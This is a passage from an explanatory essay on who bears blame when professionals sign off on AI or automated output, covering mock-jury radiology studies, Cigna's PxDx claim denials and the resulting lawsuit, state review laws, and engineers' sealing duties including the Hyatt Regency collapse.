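The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, and the patient had the same outcome. Yet the share of participants siding with the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher when AI had found the brain bleed than when the radiologist had worked without AI. For the cancer, the difference was 13.5 points. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". When AI had also missed the abnormality, participants judged the radiologist about as harshly as they did without AI, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

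Part of the penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again than one who hasn't. But participants may also have reasoned that if a machine could detect the bleed, a competent radiologist could have seen it too. That doesn't follow, because some AI systems detect patterns that people can't see, which is the difficulty Htin raised about negligence.

### What the error rates mean

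The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are clear. The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI passed as clear that contain an abnormality.

Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 brain scans, flags 100 for a bleed and passes the other 900. If its false discovery rate is 50 percent, 50 of the flagged scans show a bleed and 50 are false alarms. If its false omission rate is 1 percent, 9 of the 900 passed scans contain a bleed.

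Jurors could easily misread both rates. The AI in this example misses 9 of 59 bleeds, or about 15 percent, but a juror might think that a false omission rate of 1 percent means it misses only 1 percent of them. It is right on 941 of the 1,000 scans, though a false discovery rate of 50 percent sounds as if it is wrong half the time. The rates also depend on how common bleeds are. In a clinic where few patients have one, the same system would produce more false alarms for each real bleed, so lawyers could argue about which clinic's figures a jury should hear.

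In the brain-bleed case, telling participants the false discovery rate reduced the share siding with the plaintiff from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, which removed the AI penalty. Telling them the false omission rate reduced it from 50 to 34 percent. The changes in the cancer case were only 5.6 and 7.1 percentage points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences that small can easily arise by chance, so the good evidence that disclosing error rates helps a radiologist comes from one fictional case.

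Bernstein suspects that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts the AI once they know it makes mistakes. In the published study, he and his colleagues suggest that reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect also makes them more forgiving of human errors of perception. This would explain why low and high error rates both helped the radiologist.

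Participants may instead have used the numbers as evidence about this scan. If half of all flags are false alarms, overruling one seems less careless. If the AI is wrong about only 1 percent of the scans it passes, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, and a good radiologist might have missed it too. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling jurors that the AI found the bleed and that only 5 percent of its flags are false alarms. Reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect should still help the radiologist, but jurors who treat the number as evidence should judge the radiologist more harshly.

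A rate of 50 percent is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. In the example above, about 6 percent of all scans contain a bleed, compared with half of the flagged ones. A flag is therefore a strong reason to examine the scan again, especially before another doctor gives a drug that makes bleeding worse. Participants who heard the rate may have been too lenient if they thought the flag was uninformative. But the radiologist had also looked at the scan, and a careful look can justify putting the chance of a bleed much lower than 50 percent.

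### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, they describe a fictional 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors order a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. After the patient receives t-PA, the bleeding gets worse and causes irreversible brain damage.

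The researchers randomly assigned each of 282 participants to one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist read the scan without AI, then again after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. In the single-read version, 74.7 percent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9 percent (74 of 140) in the double-read version. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

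AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the result for the double read was close to that for a radiologist working without AI. The comparison is rough because the figure without AI comes from different participants in the earlier experiment. Before reading the case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. Many of them evidently saw the first, independent reading as a sign of care, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

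The experiment can't show whether the order or the number of readings mattered. A radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag might have received just as much credit. It also doesn't show that patients are safer with double reads, since the bleed went undetected in both versions. A benefit is plausible, because a radiologist who forms an opinion first can't be steered by a wrong AI result at that stage. But a radiologist who has already decided that a scan is clear may be slower to accept a correct flag.

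In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein described a trade-off between reading time and legal risk. If an extra reading takes three minutes and a radiologist checks 40 scans a day, double reading adds two hours of work a day. A hospital that required double reading without allowing time for it would encourage radiologists to click through the first reading, which would protect them in court but not help detect bleeds.

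A double read could also create damaging evidence. If a radiologist records a bleed, then changes the report after seeing that the AI marked the scan as clear, the record would show that the radiologist was right before deferring to the AI. Nobody knows how jurors would treat such a record, or whether a double read helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

The hospital often decides whether its software displays the AI's result before or after the first reading. The radiologist may have had no say in this but still bears the penalty for a single read. That penalty fits Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone better than blame for the missed bleed does, since detecting bleeds is the radiologist's job.

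### Why deferring is the safer choice

A radiologist who thinks an AI system's flag is wrong can overrule it or order more tests. Overruling it correctly spares the patient those tests, but nobody is likely to notice. If she overrules it and misses an abnormality, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the system had flagged it. Ordering the tests protects her whether or not the flag is right.

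Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and the radiologist believes 40 of them are clear. She is right about 39 and wrong about one. If she overrules all 40 flags, she spares 39 patients needless follow-up but misses one abnormality and may be sued for it. If she defers to the AI every time, she avoids that lawsuit, but the 39 patients undergo the needless follow-up. Baird told Penn State that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests or care, while the cost of healthcare rises for everyone. In the stroke case, a false alarm could also delay or prevent treatment with t-PA.

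Deferring to the AI can still be better for patients. Following up 39 false alarms may be worthwhile if it prevents one death. A radiologist may also be wrong more often than she thinks, like the ear specialists and residents who were usually wrong when they rejected an AI diagnosis. The incentive does harm when it leads a radiologist to follow a flag she has good medical reasons to reject. It also weakens the case for having her sign the report, since a signer who never overrules the AI can't correct its false alarms.

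The experiments directly support only part of this argument. None of them tested whether participants would blame a radiologist for following a false flag, so the claim that deferring is safe rests partly on the assumption that needless tests rarely lead to large lawsuits. Deferring to an all-clear is less safe, since half the participants still found the radiologist at fault when AI had also missed the brain bleed. Radiologists' incentive is therefore mainly to follow the AI when it flags something.

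Other doctors face a similar incentive, and it isn't limited to countries with juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented a fictional lawsuit to 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts usually rely. In the lawsuit, a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

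All three groups judged a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose as less reasonable than one who accepted it. Among the Americans, the average rating was 4.74 for the doctor who rejected the advice and 5.45 for the one who accepted it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the two doctors received statistically equivalent ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care, but more freedom when it doesn't.

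The American ratings can also be compared by the dose that the patient received:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

American participants rated the doctor 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose added only 0.29 points. Participants therefore gave at least as much weight to the AI's support as to standard practice, although both effects are modest. The experiment used a single cancer case, and Tacconelli and colleagues collected the data in 2023 and 2024, so attitudes to AI may have changed since.

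### From one juror's answer to a verdict

In the radiology experiments, each participant read a short description alone and answered one question. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, may see the scan, and have to reach a decision together, so the percentages from the experiments are not the chances of losing a lawsuit.

Deliberation could magnify the AI penalty. If six jurors formed their first opinions independently, at the rates from the brain-bleed case, at least four would initially side with the patient in about 47 percent of juries when the radiologist had worked without AI, and in about 80 percent when the radiologist had overruled a correct flag. If juries usually reached the verdict their initial majority favored, a 17-point difference between individuals would become a 33-point difference between juries. But deliberation could also reduce the difference, for example if one juror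 persuaded the others that false alarms are common.

The radiology cases also had only one defendant, the radiologist. Participants answered yes or no about the radiologist and couldn't assign part of the fault to the developer or to the hospital that chose the software. Their answers therefore don't show how a jury would divide responsibility, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver.

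Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, did let people divide fault, though not in medical malpractice cases. They gave each of 199 American participants two of four fictional cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the person using the AI, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI.

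Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 36 percent had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three of them, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, began with the same division: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15 percent in different ways:

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
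|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Spread it in proportion to the existing shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

How much blame was misplaced depends on who should bear the AI's share. If the deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, some blame was misplaced in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone should absorb the AI's share in proportion to their own blame, the figure is 27 percent. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to the view that the deployer should take all of the AI's share.

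The user's role in these cases is the closest to a signer's, so a juror who thinks an AI system failed might also put some of the blame for that failure on the radiologist. But no licensed professional signed anything in the four cases, and a juror might well treat a radiologist differently from an ordinary user.

### The responsibility people feel and the blame they receive

The signer may feel more or less responsible than jurors judge them to be. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues showed 274 people ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone in trouble. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action each time. A simulated AI system let them choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so less than 2 percent of the time. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

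Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and felt they had contributed less to it, than those with two, four or six. Having two actions rather than six made no clear difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so the overseers who felt less responsible did not compensate by holding the developer more responsible.

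No participant could have prevented the final crash, but those offered several actions still felt more responsible than those offered one. This suggests that the appearance of choice is enough to make people feel responsible. Participants with more options had also made more mistakes in the first nine videos, which may have affected their answers. Those with a single option made the best decisions in those videos because the AI always left a correct action available. Restricting the overseer's options therefore improved safety but reduced the sense of responsibility that human oversight is supposed to provide.

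*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide responsibility between two partners. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in processing loans. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human employee and either a human or an AI partner.

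In one of the studies, some of the 601 participants imagined themselves in the team and others judged an employee called Jo. The table shows the average share of responsibility they gave to themselves or to Jo.

| Partner | Imagining oneself | Judging Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 45.30 | 55.08 |
| AI system | 55.64 | 64.10 |

Replacing the human partner with AI raised Jo's share by 9 points and the participants' own share by 10. A different study in the series suggests this happened because participants thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI did, a belief that statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the shift. People seem to assume that the human in the team can question or override the machine, which is a poor assumption when the signer has two minutes per document and no power to send one back.

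Participants also gave Jo a larger share than they gave themselves, by 8.5 points with an AI partner and 9.8 with a human one. The AI partner therefore raised both felt and assigned responsibility without widening the gap between them. The drone experiment suggests that the gap could widen when an overseer has no real choice. Such an overseer feels less responsible, but an outsider who sees only a job title or a signature may still assume the overseer was free to decide. Neither study tested this directly, since Faas and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to judge the overseers, and Nyilasy and colleagues didn't restrict what Jo could do.

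A signer who feels little responsibility may check less carefully and then be shocked to receive all the blame. Conversely, a signer may feel guilty about an error they had no chance of finding. Outsiders can correct some of their misjudgment if they learn how the person worked, as the jurors did when they read about the double read. However, the bank studies asked participants to choose between the two team members, so they couldn't blame the bank that had paired Jo with the AI. The drone experiment didn't ask about the deployer either.

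Employers may hope that telling signers they are responsible will make them more careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 licensed physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice and could then revise the diagnosis. Physicians who had read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 percent of the time, against 59.2 percent in the control group. Those who had read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6 percent of the time, though that drop could be due to chance.

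Another group of physicians received reminders of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and this group was right 71.7 percent of the time. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them risked a real lawsuit. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start to ignore such reminders if they saw them every day.

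## Insurance doctors who signed denials in batches

The physicians in those experiments had a case to read. But company doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused to pay for tests and treatments without opening the patient's file, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum. Their system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), was rule-based software that compared billing codes with a list and used no machine learning. Even so, a doctor who approves a computer's output without reading it is in much the same position whichever kind of software produced it.

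### How PxDx worked

When doctors bill an insurer, they submit codes for the procedure and the patient's diagnosis. Cigna made a list of the diagnoses that justified certain tests and treatments. Its software approved payment for claims whose codes matched the list and sent the rest to medical directors, doctors Cigna employs to review claims, who could deny them as not medically necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said it took 10 seconds to do 50 claims.

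Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. At one minute per claim, that would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year.

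Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Regulators told ProPublica they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise. California's regulations also call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". A medical director's signature on a denial letter suggests to patients and regulators that a doctor has done this work.

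The review requirement had also protected patients indirectly, by making denials expensive. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to deny them. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors.

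In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, it had paid for every such test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. Another company document estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

### Could the doctors have caught a wrong denial?

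Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Spending longer on the codes would not have helped the doctor, because the software had presumably compared them correctly. The mistake was to treat the mismatch as proof that this patient didn't need the test, and she needed his medical record to discover that. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

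A doctor who has the patient's records can still get it wrong. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records didn't show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An independent doctor overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

It is less clear whether the medical directors could have refused to work this way. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) gives the account of Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed requests for approval before treatment, a separate process from PxDx. She caught errors in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy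 evaluation. Day says her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. Her account doesn't show how Cigna treated doctors who questioned PxDx, but it suggests that careful checking could put a reviewer's career at risk.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings. Cigna said that the review doesn't stop anyone from receiving care because it takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for the unpaid amount.

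In a longer statement, Cigna said the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all the company's claims. It also said that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

These percentages are consistent with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months. A low denial rate is good for most patients, but it doesn't measure how carefully a doctor looked at the claims Cigna denied.

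The two accounts conflict on that point. Cigna says that a physician individually reviews each claim whose codes don't match, and that the system sends no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and wrote that medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Even if that is right, the directors were mostly looking at what the software had already compared.

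Cigna's best argument is that a fixed rule can be a sensible way to decide about cheap, routine tests. Some of these tests are wasteful, and a published list treats patients more consistently than hundreds of hurried doctors would. This supports letting software decide openly, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a doctor decided.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Several lawsuits followed the article. The main one, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in federal court in California in July 2023. Six patients allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that Cigna promised them decisions by a medical director and gave them decisions by an algorithm. They made three claims:

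- Cigna owed them the benefits it had denied.
- It had breached its fiduciary duty, the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interests and according to the plan's terms.
- It had violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices.

The first two claims rest on ERISA, the federal law that governs benefit plans at private employers. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that no plaintiff had identified a plan term that the denials violated.

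In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't shown which terms of their plans entitled them to payment. He also dismissed the other two claims for three of the plaintiffs, after a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims and they offered no evidence to the contrary. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named.

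Drozd let the rest proceed. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because its doctors signed the denials. Drozd answered that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to a California statute under which only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, at an average of 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

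At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna broke the law or that its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. But he did reject the legal argument that a signature is enough regardless of what the signer did, so the ruling matters to any deployer that relies on a nominal sign-off to meet a requirement for human judgment.

Cigna (2025) admitted in its formal answer to the complaint that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though a very simple one.

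By August 2026, only two plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Samantha Dababneh had a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch had injections for a pinched nerve. Rentsch brought his state-law claim too late, so only Dababneh can still pursue that claim. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx, with the last brief on that request due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

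A similar class action, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023), is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases are sharing documents and witness interviews. Another plaintiff withdrew her suit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

### What state laws now require of the reviewer

California has since added to the statute that Drozd applied. The Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, covers health insurers that use artificial intelligence, an algorithm or any other software tool to review whether care is medically necessary. Under this wording, it doesn't matter whether PxDx counts as an algorithm.

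The act forbids the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A medical director who saw only billing codes could not meet that standard.

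The act therefore covers the reviewer's information and formal authority. California sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, but the act doesn't set a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of claims per reviewer. It also doesn't specifically protect a reviewer whose employer threatens to fire her for working slowly.

Other states have passed comparable laws:

- **Arizona** requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law took effect in July 2026.
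- **Texas** has barred the companies and staff who review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, since September 2025. The state's insurance commissioner may audit their use of such systems.
- **Maryland** passed a law in 2025 that largely follows California's.

Arizona's rule is the hardest to reconcile with signing 50 denials at once, but none of these four laws sets a minimum time per claim. Suppose an AI system summarises a 200-page medical record and recommends denial, and the insurer gives the reviewer three minutes. She has the legal authority to disagree and access to everything she needs, but she can't read the record in that time. The insurer could still call this an individual review. A regulator could check this by asking for the insurer's productivity records, the kind that revealed the 1.2 seconds at Cigna.

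State laws also have limited reach. ERISA overrides many state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's requirement for a licensed reviewer falls within this exception, partly because it stops people from buying cheaper insurance that lets someone or something other than a licensed reviewer decide. The exception generally doesn't help employees in the common arrangement where the employer pays claims from its own funds and hires an insurer only to administer the plan.

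### Who bore the consequences

Patients were the first to suffer, through unpaid bills and months of appeals. After the article, Cigna faced most of the known consequences. It has had to defend the lawsuits, and HealthLeaders reports that a U.S. House committee opened an investigation of the company. The named defendants in *Kisting-Leung* are Cigna companies, and in May 2025 neither side expected to add anyone else. The doctors were also affected, since ProPublica named three medical directors and published their denial counts. A licensing board could also discipline a doctor for signing without a review, whatever happens to the company in court.

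Cigna drew most of the blame partly because it had made the promises and owed the legal duties. ERISA's fiduciary duty applied to it as the plans' administrator, and California's rules on medical review apply mainly to insurers. In the Wyoming case against Walmart, by contrast, Rule 11 applied directly to the lawyers who signed.

The scale of the denials also made it hard to see them as one doctor's mistake, because 60,000 in a month from one doctor looks like company policy. There was no sudden accident with one person at the controls, and reporters had internal documents describing the system before the public heard about it. Investigators had similarly traced the Therac-25's fault before its accidents became widely known.

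If ProPublica's account is right, the PxDx signatures were clearly nominal. But on the evidence so far, the doctors have not served as a moral crumple zone, because most of the blame has gone to the company that designed the process.

The doctors still bear some blame, because they must have known that they hadn't read the files, even though they may not have known which denials were wrong. They resemble the lawyers who signed briefs without reading them, but the doctors' employer had designed the whole process around signing without reading.

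Cigna also used the signature as its main defence, arguing that its doctors had made the decisions. If Drozd had accepted that argument, neither the doctors nor Cigna would have had to answer in his court for how the company made these decisions. Patients would have been left with the bills, including the 95 percent Cigna did not expect to appeal.

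## AI-drafted reports: the engineer's seal and Deloitte's refund

An American engineer would struggle to rely on a signature the way Cigna did, because state licensing laws forbid engineers to seal work they did not direct. A nominal sign-off is therefore a violation even if the work is sound and nobody is hurt.

Many other professional reports carry no seal. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the government a report with invented references. The firm was responsible for the report under its contract, and it repaid part of its fee.

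### What an engineer's seal certifies

An engineer's seal is an ink or electronic stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. State boards license engineers in the United States, and many building plans need a seal to get a permit. An engineer who seals a drawing certifies that they prepared it or were in responsible charge of it, and accepts professional responsibility for it. The seal doesn't guarantee that the work is free of errors.

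Before sealing engineering work, an engineer must have had direct control over it, which is called responsible charge. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the society's definition of the term as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Under this definition, an engineer who only reviews finished drawings has not been in responsible charge, however carefully they read them.

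Engineers call the forbidden practice "plan stamping". One reason to forbid it is that a finished drawing often leaves out the assumptions behind it, so an engineer who reviews only the finished drawing may not notice that somebody assumed the wrong load. Another is that the officials who issue building permits rely on the seal and don't usually repeat the calculations. They couldn't rely on it if engineers were allowed to seal strangers' drawings for a fee.

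Lawyers have more freedom, since they may sign a brief that a colleague drafted if they make a reasonable inquiry first. The stricter rule could help a signer under pressure. If it applied to the arborist with 240 reports a day, she would break it each time she signed, whether or not a branch later fell. She could cite her licence as a reason to refuse, and the contractor would have trouble finding another arborist who could lawfully work at that speed. But if she gave in, the licensing board could punish her for signing, even though the contractor had set the quota.

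### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways collapsed in the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year. The walkways had hung from the ceiling on steel rods, one at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second.

In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway, with a nut supporting each walkway. To fit the upper nut, workers would have had to cut a screw thread along a long stretch of the rod. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and one from there to the second-floor walkway. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* reports that this change increased the number of rods from six to twelve.

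Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each hanging point. With a single rod, the top of the rod carries 2P, but the connection at the fourth floor carries only P, because the lower walkway hangs directly from the rod. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the connection there carries both loads, 2P. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope bears the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much.

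The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, tested specimens from the debris and concluded that the walkways' connections had probably failed because they were too weak, according to *Engineers' Liability* (1985), a law review article. The bureau also found that the original design would have had only about 60 percent of the strength the city's building code required. The change doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak.

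Jack Gillum, president of the project's structural engineering firm, G.C.E. International, sealed the structural drawings, which showed the single rods. The two rods appeared in the shop drawings, the detailed plans a fabricator works from. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer under Gillum, approved the change. According to STRUCTURE magazine, he vouched for its soundness without doing what he later admitted was necessary to confirm it. Neither he nor Gillum reviewed the shop drawings. A technician checked sizes and materials, although the firm's policy called for a closer review of connections that had no backup.

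### Duncan v. Missouri Board

Missouri's licensing board began disciplinary proceedings against Duncan, Gillum and their firm in 1984, and both men lost their Missouri licences. They argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this defence in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988).

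The court reasoned that state law makes a specific engineer personally responsible for a project, and that the seal shows who that engineer is. By sealing the structural drawings, Gillum had accepted responsibility for the whole engineering project and its documents, except any he expressly disclaimed. The duty was nondelegable, so neither industry custom nor commercial pressure could transfer it to the fabricator.

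The court also upheld a finding of gross negligence, which here meant conscious indifference to a professional duty, though nobody suggested that the engineers had wanted the walkways to fall. The duty to check a structure exists because an unsafe one is likely to hurt people, and the court treated indifference to the duty as indifference to that harm.

The ruling was about licences and didn't establish that a seal alone makes an engineer liable for damages. People who sue engineers often cite *Duncan* to argue that a seal alone is enough, according to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, a guide to Missouri law. In the civil cases over the collapse, victims and their families received at least $140 million, much of it from the hotel's owner.

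Gillum had too much control to be a moral crumple zone. He was both the signer and the head of the firm, so he could have refused the change or assigned a qualified engineer to review the shop drawings, and he couldn't say that an employer had denied him time or information. He also had the skill to find the flaw, and later said that a first-year engineering student could have worked it out.

Other people also contributed to the collapse. The fabricator proposed the change, and the hotel's owner had declined to pay for an engineer to inspect the work on site. The licensing board could discipline only the people and firms it licensed, so we can't infer from its decision how to divide the blame among everyone involved. But the decision did spare the technician, who had much less control, from the fate of the law clerk in the Pennsylvania case.

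### An engineer who drafted with AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the sealing rule to AI in case 24-02. The board publishes opinions about anonymous engineers and, unlike a state board, can't suspend a licence. This case concerned Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer who was less confident as a writer and had relied on a mentor to review drafts.

After the mentor retired, Engineer A used AI on two jobs for the same client. One was a report on a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The other was plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A had no experience with the drafting tool, which was new to the market.

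| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A's check | Compared key facts with journal articles and searched for copied wording | Did a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client noticed | Minor problems of grammar and clarity, and a style that seemed to come from two authors | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required |
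| The board's conclusion | Partly ethical: the review was thorough, but Engineer A shared the client's data without permission and left out technical citations | Using the tool was acceptable, but sealing its output without responsible charge was unethical |

The client noticed the design errors and told Engineer A to revise the plans. The board still found a violation, because Engineer A had already sealed documents without responsible charge of them. A patient would find it much harder to bring a negligence claim if a physician failed to check an AI-drafted message but the message did no harm.

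The board separately concluded that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to tell a client about their use of AI unless the contract requires it, but it advised them to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. This is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion of the case, where it said that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work.

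The board compared using AI with supervising an intern. It said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. The board also relied on two of its earlier opinions. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design software if they or people under their direction had prepared them. In 1998 it considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. The engineer then offered design services without experience in the field, which the board called unethical.

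The board's reasoning about the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing finished work is not enough. The board approved of Engineer A's control over the report largely because Engineer A reviewed it thoroughly after the AI had drafted it. Engineer A had also gathered information and refined the prompts earlier. But Engineer A had supplied the information for the design documents too, so the main difference between the two jobs was how well Engineer A checked the result.

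A late check makes more sense for a report than for a design, because a reader can compare each statement in a report with its source. On a drawing, two short rods look as tidy as one long one, and a reviewer who confirms every dimension could still miss the doubled load. An engineer who let an AI system propose such a connection would have to trace the load through it and calculate its strength. An engineer who had already set the loads and constraints would be much more likely to spot the problem.

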